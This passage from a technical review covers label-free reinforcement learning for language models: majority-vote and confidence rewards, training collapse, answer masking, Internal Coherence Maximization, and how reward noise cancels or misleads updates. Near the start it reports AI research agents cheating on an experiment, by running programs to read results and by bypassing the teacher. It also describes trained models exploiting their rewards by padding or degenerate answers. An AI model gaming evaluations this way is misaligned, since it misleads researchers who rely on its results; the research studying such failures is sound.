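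The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47, twice the human result). The second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems and found no statistically significant improvement. It cautions that this was one early trial with a simple scoring method, but adds that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they are given.

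The server may have contributed to this. Every PGR score depends on gold labels, so hundreds of hours of trial and error against the server amount to a search guided by those labels. Burns and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because they checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the text datasets. Neither these checks nor the tuning in the wrong-over-wrong experiments would be possible without gold labels.

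Some of the agents cheated. On a coding task where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, one agent realised it could run the program and read off the result. On mathematics, another noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to always choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified both entries, but outside an experiment about teachers, the second method would be a legitimate way to train a model without an answer key.

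## Using a model's agreement with itself as the reward

When a model tries the same mathematics problem many times, its correct attempts all reach the same answer, while its mistakes tend to be spread over many different ones. The most frequent answer is usually more likely to be right than any single attempt. Anthropic's agent used this to work around its weak teacher. A student can also train without a teacher, by being rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

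### Rewarding the most frequent answer

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. The student answers a question 64 times, and a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each attempt. The most frequent answer, $\hat a$, takes the place of the gold label, and each attempt earns a majority-vote reward:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{64} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

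Attempts that end in $\hat a$ get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. GRPO updates the student on 32 of the attempts, and the updated student then answers again for a new vote.

"Test-time" means that the student trains on the test questions themselves. With gold labels this would be cheating, but here the student never sees a correct answer. Zuo and colleagues report these accuracies before and after training:

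| Student | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AMC is an easier American competition than AIME. The gains are large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions. Mistral-Nemo solved only 0.8% of the AIME problems before training, so it had few correct answers to agree on, and it solved none afterwards.

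Other groups have had similar results. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the method on Qwen3-4B and raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 31.7 to 54.0. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) trained only about 100,000 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B and froze the rest, but the model's accuracy on 4,500 competition problems outside the training set still rose from 46.3% to 70.9%. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold much new mathematics, so the training probably brings out abilities the model already had.

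Zuo and colleagues found that the student overtakes the original model's majority-vote accuracy, even though it learns from majority votes. This is partly because the votes improve along with the student, and partly because a wrong label still produces many correct rewards. Suppose that 10 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and 50 scatter over other wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong label, but the 50 scattered attempts correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. In the *CoVerRL* experiments (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), about 95% of rewards were correct early in training, although only about 70% of the labels were.

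That 95% is a little too favorable. In the example, GRPO reinforces only the ten attempts with the popular wrong answer, giving each an advantage of +2.3. The four correct attempts get −0.43, the same as the attempts with other wrong answers.

### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires short answers that can match exactly. For longer texts, a developer can reward the student's confidence in what it writes. Take an answer of $T$ tokens. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the student gave to the token it wrote at position $t$, and $\pi_t$ its whole distribution over possible tokens there. The entropy $H(\pi_t) = -\sum_v \pi_t(v)\log\pi_t(v)$ measures how undecided the student was. It is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 if one of them has a 99% chance. He and colleagues compare four such rewards:

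| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | the whole answer was likely |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ | the typical token was likely |
| Negative entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | few tokens were in contention |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,\pi_t)$ | the distributions were far from uniform |

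$U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. All four assume that a confident answer is more likely to be correct, while voting makes the same assumption about a frequent answer.

### More samples don't correct a wrong majority

A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons. The student may give the right answer most often overall but happen to give a wrong one more often in a particular sample, or it may give a wrong answer most often overall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two cases in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

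They analyse questions with two possible answers. If the student is right with probability $\rho$ on each attempt, the chance that a vote among $m$ attempts differs from the student's true favourite is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-2m(\rho - \tfrac12)^2\big)$$

For a student that is right 60% of the time, the vote is wrong at most 13% of the time with 101 attempts and at most 0.2% of the time with 301. But for a student that is right 40% of the time, by the same formula, the vote is wrong at least 87% of the time with 101 attempts and at least 99.8% of the time with 301. More attempts only make the label more likely to be the student's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

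Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Vakada and colleagues give a bound for $K$ possible answers and $G$ attempts, where $\Delta$ is the correct answer's lead over the most popular wrong one:

$$\Pr[\text{wrong label}] \le (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{G\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

This bound holds only if $\Delta$ is positive, and it is loose when the lead is small. With five possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, it guarantees an error rate below 5% only after nearly 900 attempts.

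Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside information, a developer generally can't tell when the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, because a confident mistake looks like a confident correct answer. Their method therefore addresses only sampling error. It makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

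### Why training sharpens what the model already favours

He and colleagues derive what these rewards do to a student over time. If a student maximises its reward minus the KL penalty, its probability for each attempt $y$ becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so attempts that end in the most frequent answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over all others. If the student gave that answer with probability $p$ before the step, the optimum after it is

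$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a majority share of 0.4, the optimum raises that share to 0.64. Repeating the optimisation from each new share gives 0.83 and then 0.93. Each step multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct.

Under the theorem, the favoured answer's share approaches 1 if it stays the favourite and every update raises its share. Real updates go only part of the way to each optimum. He et al. call this convergence "sharpening" and show that confidence rewards have a similar effect.

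The share rises from 0.64 to 0.83 only if the KL penalty is measured from the latest version of the student each time. With a frozen reference model and $\beta = 1$, it would stop at 0.64. Freezing the reference offers little protection in practice, because developers usually set $\beta$ far lower. At a typical value of 0.005, the factor is $e^{200}$, and the share is practically 1 at the first optimum.

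Sharpening is useful when the student's most common answers are mostly right. Suppose the most common answer is correct on 70% of questions, but only 40% of individual attempts are correct. Complete sharpening would raise accuracy from 40% to 70%, but no higher.

Rewarding the student for agreeing with itself also makes its attempts less varied. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on the 2025 AIME and tested it on AMC problems. Its accuracy on single attempts rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. A developer who can check answers easily and plans to sample many of them might be better off with the untrained model.

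To see whether training ever corrects a mistake, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its original top answer.

Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong and trained a copy of the model on each. All six copies learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. This may be how students overtake their initial majority vote, which the theorem rules out if the most common answer to each question never changes. However, a student that improves by practising wrong answers may be learning something general, such as how to present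 a final answer in the expected format, since it can't be learning from the content of those answers.

### Early gains, then decline

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with gold labels and once with majority votes. At first the votes worked as well as the gold labels or slightly better. Then accuracy on the test problems began to fall, while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

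Better settings only delayed the collapse. Models trained on five self-generated rewards eventually got worse under nearly every tested combination of sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts. Even a run combining all the settings that had helped collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. How long a student trains before collapsing seems to depend mainly on the model it started from.

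The five rewards failed in three different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually and lasted the longest.
- The probability reward made answers too short. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so 100 tokens at 99% each score 0.37, but 200 such tokens score only 0.13.
- The other two rewards, average log-probability and negative entropy, led to repetition. They average over tokens, and a student can raise the average by padding its answer with text that is easy to predict.

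Whether training collapsed also depended on the size of the dataset. All students trained for 600 steps, but those trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the runs for the three smallest sizes with different random seeds gave the same pattern. Training at test time on 40 AMC problems was also stable and improved results on AMC and AIME. Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was confidently wrong still improved results on other problems, without collapse.

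He et al. suggest that a student can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the student trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32. That difference seems rather small to explain why only the student trained on 512 problems collapsed. Another reason may be that the student soon agrees with itself completely on a small set, so every advantage becomes zero and training effectively stops before it can do much damage.

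Training by majority vote can still fail on a small test set. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on Minerva, a benchmark of physics-based mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 14.5% and then dropped sharply.

### A student that answers 1 to everything

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest collapse on record in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on 7,500 competition problems. By the end, it answered "1" to almost every question, and its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. Meanwhile, its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the presumed maximum of 2 (one point for matching the vote and one for the right format).

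The student could still do some mathematics. On a problem that asked for the sum of the two values of $x$ at which a curve has vertical asymptotes, it correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

The sharpening theorem alone doesn't predict this. If training had only made the student's initially most common answer to each question more likely, its accuracy would have settled at that of its initial majority votes, which is usually higher than that of single attempts. Instead, one answer became the most common even on questions where it initially wasn't.

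Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model using the same parameters for every question. When "1" wins the vote on one question, training makes it slightly more likely on all of them, so it wins more votes in the next round. Because the questions share this error, its effects add up across a batch instead of cancelling out. The KL penalty does little to stop it, because the penalty is a sum over tokens and changing a one-token answer adds much less to it than changing a long chain of reasoning. Once every attempt ends in "1", all advantages are zero and the reward no longer pushes the student to change back.

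A stronger starting model delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, but after ten passes through the data, accuracy had dropped to 75.1%.

### Abstaining when the vote is split

A developer can refuse to reward any answer when the vote has no clear winner. This matters because GRPO gives extra weight to rare rewards. If a fraction $f$ of the attempts match the vote, each of them gets the advantage

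$$\hat A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each matching attempt has a weight of 1 when half the attempts agree and 3 when a tenth agree, so the student learns most strongly from it when the vote is least trustworthy. Fewer attempts match when only a tenth agree, but their combined effect on the student is still 60% of what it is when half agree.

Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and generated with above-average uncertainty, whether or not any answer earns the reward. The penalised answers were almost always wrong, since wrong answers are much easier to find than right ones.

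For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 attempts per question, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 41.6% to 49.3%. Most of the gain came from Minerva, where plain voting collapsed and the new method reached 41.6%. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 2.8 points, nearly all of it from the 2025 AIME (16.8% to 26.9%).

The penalties seem to matter at least as much as the abstentions. With Qwen2.5-3B, removing the thresholds lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 8.4% to 3.9%, and removing the penalties lowered it to 1.2%. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to one or two problems. On AMC, removing the thresholds made almost no difference.

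Abstaining can also hurt performance. The same 3B model scored 29.5% on Minerva with abstention and 31.6% with plain voting. Physics answers often come in several equivalent forms or with different rounding, which splits the vote for the correct answer and makes the method abstain too often. No threshold helps when most attempts agree on the same wrong answer.

### Training a verifier alongside

To catch wrong answers that win the vote, Pan and colleagues have the student read several of the solutions that led to the winning answer and judge whether each is correct. If it judges at least half to be wrong, they drop the question for that round. They also train the student as a verifier, labelling solutions that led to the winning answer as correct and solutions that led to the rarest answer as incorrect. The student then practises correcting the solutions it judges to be wrong.

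With plain voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during training, and the share of correct labels stayed near 70%. With the verifier, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%.

Across three models, the average gain over plain voting was 4.7 to 5.9 points when the models could check and revise their answers at test time, and 2.7 to 3.8 points on first attempts alone. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as a verifier on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

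It is a little surprising that this works, since the verifier learns from the same votes it is supposed to correct. Flaws in reasoning probably look similar across questions, so a verifier that learns to recognise them where the vote is right can also spot them where the vote is wrong. It would help less against a misconception that affects all of the student's reasoning.

Self-checking is more promising when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tried it on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with only its own verdicts as the reward. Two base models started to exploit their own verdicts after about 200 steps, but the accuracy of their rewards then recovered.

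*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks candidate answers with external tools before the vote becomes a reward. The tools add information that doesn't come from the student, so they can overturn a wrong majority answer. But the method only works on tasks that the tools can check.

### Masking the answer

Ye and colleagues still compute the reward by vote, but they leave the final answer out of the update, so the reward affects only the reasoning and formatting that come before the answer. The student can no longer increase its reward simply by making "1" more likely, and must instead change the reasoning that leads to its answers.

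They made two other changes. First, they rewarded each attempt with the share of votes its answer received, instead of 0 or 1. This keeps some of the information about minority answers that is lost in a plain vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticises this loss. Second, they showed the student pairs of its own solutions, asked for a final answer based on each pair, and added those answers to the vote. Eight attempts produce 56 extra votes this way. Sampling 64 full attempts instead took 3.6 times as long and gave slightly worse results.

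The averages over nine benchmarks were:

| Student | Before training | Majority vote | Masked method | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The masked method's advantage over plain voting is larger than the table shows. Plain voting collapses, so Ye and colleagues report its best checkpoint, which they found using a validation set with known answers. The masked method stayed stable for ten passes through the data, and with it the 14B model that had declined under plain voting finished at 80.3%.

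Further tests support their explanation. When the answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, training remained stable. At half, it slowly got worse, and at three quarters, it collapsed quickly. Training without masking also collapsed in a writing task with an entropy reward on the answer, where the student learned to submit only three dots because they are easy to predict. With masking, its writing score dipped and then recovered.

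Masking doesn't make the votes more accurate, so the student can still learn reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer. On three competitions published after Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with masking solved 3.3% of problems per attempt, compared with 2.2% for plain voting and 4.2% for gold labels. All three rates are low, and masking trails gold labels by more, in relative terms, than on the older benchmarks, some of whose problems the model may have seen in pretraining.

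Another approach, used by Bai and colleagues, is to have the student paraphrase each question and then count votes across all the versions. This raised Qwen3-4B's average to 61.5, from 54.0 with plain voting. It should help most against mistakes that depend on how the question is worded.

### Labels that predict one another

All the methods so far look for agreement among answers to a single question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) looks for agreement across a whole dataset. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false, or a set of comparisons as right or wrong, without gold labels. It searches for the labels that make the most sense together, according to a pretrained model.

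The main part of the score is mutual predictability. The model reads every example with its label except one, and predicts the missing label. If the labels all follow one idea that the model understands, such as whether the arithmetic is correct, each label is easy to predict from the others. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; \mathcal{I}(D)$$

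where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms and $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct, for instance, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. Without this second term, the search could label every claim true, which would be perfectly predictable and useless.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so the search builds them up gradually:

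1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely, given the existing labels.
3. It repairs any contradictions, changing older labels if that gives a better score.
4. It keeps the result if the score has gone up. If the score has gone down by some amount $d$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $\tau$ shrinks over time.

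Accepting some bad steps early helps the search recover from poor starting labels. With $\tau = 2$, the search accepts a drop of 1 about 61% of the time, and with $\tau = 0.1$ almost never. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled, so it can change the random labels it started with.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. This worked as well as training on gold labels for judging solutions to school arithmetic problems and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It clearly beat training on crowd workers' labels for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chat answers. The researchers were suspicious of such good results, so they repeated the runs on files with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

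They also tested guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which models are much better than people. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as gold labels. This is closer to the real problem than most weak-to-strong experiments, because the weak supervisors were actual people.

In the largest test, ICM labelled 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, which was then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A second assistant was trained with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two had similar average scores, though the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus, so they aren't direct evidence of what users would prefer.

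ICM avoids the feedback loop that caused the collapse to "1" because the model that scores the labels stays frozen during the search. But like voting, it can produce labels that are coherent but wrong. If the model represents popular beliefs clearly, labels based on those beliefs could predict one another as well as correct labels do. The TruthfulQA results suggest that this didn't happen with a 70-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ICM did somewhat worse than gold labels.

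ICM also can't find a criterion that the model has no reason to apply. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they used ICM to label which poem in each pair was better, the labels matched this reader's preferences no better than chance. The same would presumably happen with a company's house style or an unusual legal standard.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why ICM works by treating ICM, debate between models and repeated self-training as versions of one procedure, which looks for the set of behaviours that is most likely as a whole under a pretrained model. In this theory, coherence is a way to avoid overfitting when gold labels are few, because many rules may fit those labels and the most coherent one is the best guess. The full training process therefore still needs labels, although the search itself does not.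 A few labelled pairs might be enough to make ICM work even on the sun poems, by ruling out the usual idea of a good poem and letting coherence determine the rest.

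## Which label errors cancel out and which mislead training

Two sets of labels with the same share of mistakes can have opposite effects on a student. Unrelated mistakes push the student in many different directions and mostly cancel within a batch, while mistakes that follow one rule add up. The student that learned to answer "1" to everything is an extreme case of mistakes adding up.

### Random flips shrink the update

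Suppose a faulty checker flips each reward independently with probability $\varepsilon$, so that some correct answers get 0 and some wrong ones get 1. An answer that deserves the reward $r$ then receives, on average,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

The final $\varepsilon$ is the same for every answer, so it disappears when training subtracts the group's average. This leaves the correct expected update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. The update keeps 80% of its size when 10% of rewards are flipped, 40% when 30% are flipped, and none when half are flipped. Its direction stays the same at any flip rate below 50%. The flips also add noise, which averages out as the batch grows.

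Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that something similar explains why majority-vote rewards work so well at first, even though the majority is often wrong. Training adds up the gradients (the parameter changes computed from each question) over a whole batch before updating the student. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the student's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and matters only if other wrong labels change the parameters in the same direction.

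### Comparing two rewards on the same answers

To test this, Wilson and colleagues needed to know which way the student would have moved under different rewards. They had a model answer each question 16 times. For each answer, they computed the gradient that would make it more likely and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, and the reward only sets the weights, so they could calculate the update for any reward from the same answers without training again.

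They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold-label updates have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different questions (between 0.37 and 0.84 for the models tested), because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues correct for this by splitting the questions into two halves and measuring three cosines across the halves: majority vote against gold ($X$), gold against gold ($Y$) and majority vote against majority vote ($Z$). The corrected cosine is

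$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three values were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which gives a corrected cosine of about 1. The vote's update differed from the gold update no more than two gold updates differed from each other. The same held for four other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with corrected cosines between 0.997 and 1.013. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

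### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, which acts roughly like a lower learning rate and does little harm as long as it stays well below 1. The sideways part $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, and $R_\perp$ is its length relative to the gold update.

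How large the misdirection gets depends on how vectors add. Unrelated vectors partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Vectors that share even a slight common direction eventually grow in proportion to their number. The mean pairwise alignment $\rho$, roughly the average cosine between the gradients of two questions, measures how much they share. If the majority is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch, Proposition 2 of the paper states that

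$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and gold gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are their alignments. Take 30% wrong labels, equal gradient sizes and a gold alignment of 0.022, which is what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions where its majority answer was right. The misdirection is then:

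| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as aligned as the signal ($\rho_e = 0.022$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The two kinds of error look almost the same in a small batch. With larger batches, the unrelated errors shrink, but the aligned ones never fall below 0.3.

The majority vote's measured errors are the kind that cancel out. At the start of training, their gradients had an average alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a purely random reward.

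The gold signal was weaker on questions where the student was weaker. Its alignment, $\rho_g$, was only 0.0066 on questions where the majority answer was wrong. The signal starts to dominate at a batch size of about $1/\rho_g$, which is around 45 questions for an alignment of 0.022 but around 150 for 0.0066. Hard tasks therefore probably need larger batches for label errors to cancel out.

### The same error rate with opposite results

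The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Wilson and colleagues that held the error rate fixed. They took the gold rewards for one set of answers and flipped some at random. They then flipped about the same number by a rule, choosing the rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
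| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Length-based flips | 10% | 0.77 |
| Length-based flips | 20% | 0.29 |
| Length-based flips | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen attempt | 19% | 0.96 |
| Reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Length of the answer | – | −0.42 |

The last two rewards are continuous scores, so they have no error rate. When 31% of the rewards were flipped based on length, the update pointed slightly away from the gold-label update, even though the rest were correct. Long answers probably had a disproportionate effect, because an answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens.

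A negative cosine also shows that a shared error can do harm that Proposition 2 doesn't cover, since the proposition describes only the part of the error perpendicular to the gold update. An update that points away from gold needs a $\beta$ above 1, which means the errors have more than cancelled the signal.

Alignment alone doesn't predict the damage either. The reward model's errors were more aligned with one another (0.054) than those of the length-based flips (0.042 to 0.048), yet its update stayed close to the gold-label update. The size of the errors and the direction they share also matter. A small bias in the reward model is still a concern over a long run, since larger batches can't remove it.

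Majority voting produced only 7.5% wrong rewards because, even when the majority answer is wrong, attempts that give a different wrong answer still correctly get 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in the original test-time reinforcement learning experiments, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

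### Does a vote add information?

The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues supports the usual view that a majority vote gives a student model no information it doesn't already have. Their training runs on single problems showed that this is largely true of each question taken by itself.

In a batch, however, the student can apply what it learns from correctly labelled questions to the others. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on 134 hard held-out problems (three overlapped with the training set, which made no real difference). The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%, compared with the 7% expected to change just from drawing new samples. Only three of the 68 right majorities became wrong. The first update also made correct answers more likely on 82% of the questions in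 the training batch that had a wrong majority.

So both views can be right in different situations. A student that trains on few questions, or repeats the same ones, mostly reinforces its existing answers, but when the questions are many and varied, the errors can cancel before they do much harm. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps on about 5,000 of 29,000 problems, so the student had little chance to see any problem twice. Their results therefore don't contradict the collapses that other researchers saw over several passes through the data.

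Some of the agreement between votes and gold labels may also come from formatting. Both rewards give 0 to an answer that the program can't read, and about a third of the answers were unreadable at the first step. A student could improve under either reward just by learning to put its answer in a box. Formatting can't explain all of the improvement, because majority accuracy on the hard problems rose too, and that vote excludes unreadable answers.

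Gold labels still trained a better model. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote rewards and to 0.845 with gold labels. Majority-vote rewards produced about 90% of the gold labels' gain in single-attempt accuracy but only about a quarter of their gain in majority-vote accuracy. They mostly made the student more likely to give answers it already favoured.

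It isn't obvious why the two runs should separate if every update points the right way, and doubling the batch didn't clearly close the gap. One possible reason for the gap is that errors from different steps point in slightly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients, so they accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict but more slowly than the signal.

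Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They trained only one model, from a family that sometimes improves even with meaningless rewards, and their runs were short. At step 10, the advantage of gold labels was not much larger than the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

The main comparison leaves out questions where every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, a limit that matters more for hard tasks. There were 92 such questions among the 256 in the first batch. Gold labels produce no update on them, but a majority vote often does, and if every attempt was wrong, that update is pure error. Including these questions raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985. On a task where most questions have no correct attempt, majority voting would depend almost entirely on its errors cancelling out.

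### False positives and false negatives

Real checkers rarely reject correct answers and accept wrong ones at the same rate. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates into one number:

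$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

For the two checkers above, $J$ is about 0.90 and 0.50. With equal error rates $\varepsilon$ of both kinds it is $1-2\varepsilon$, the shrinkage factor from before. If $p$ is the share of the student's answers that are wrong and $\eta$ is the learning rate, they derive that under GRPO

$$\dot p = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

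where $\dot p$ is the rate of change of $p$, and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether the student improves. With $J$ above zero, errors die out eventually, and noise affects only how long that takes. With $J$ below zero, the student gets steadily worse. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial noise, the change from learning to unlearning came at $J = 0$, as predicted.

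When most answers are wrong, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do, even at the same $J$, because they add more noise. For a student that is wrong 80% of the time and a checker with $J = 0.3$, the formula predicts about 30% faster learning if the checker misses 60% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones than if those two rates are reversed. Experiments at $J = 0.3$ showed the same pattern. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

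False negatives slow training more in its later stages. Near the end, the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$ with a perfect checker but only as $1/t$ if the checker rejects some correct answers. Reducing the remaining errors tenfold then takes ten times as long instead of about three times, so a developer may have to stop training before the errors disappear.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with a KL penalty, noisy rewards also lower the accuracy at which a student settles, however long it trains. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty's pull towards the reference model, so the two balance sooner. In their experiments on GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with clean rewards, 69.4% at $J = 0.7$ and 48.4% at $J = 0.1$. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it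 in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

More compute doesn't seem to close the accuracy gap caused by noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* increased the number of attempts per question for two small Qwen2.5 models, and the gap persisted.

### Errors shared within one question

Errors can also be shared among the attempts at one question but not across questions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared several error patterns while training Qwen3-8B on short Python problems. Sometimes they inverted the test results of every attempt at a question, and sometimes only those of individual attempts chosen at random.

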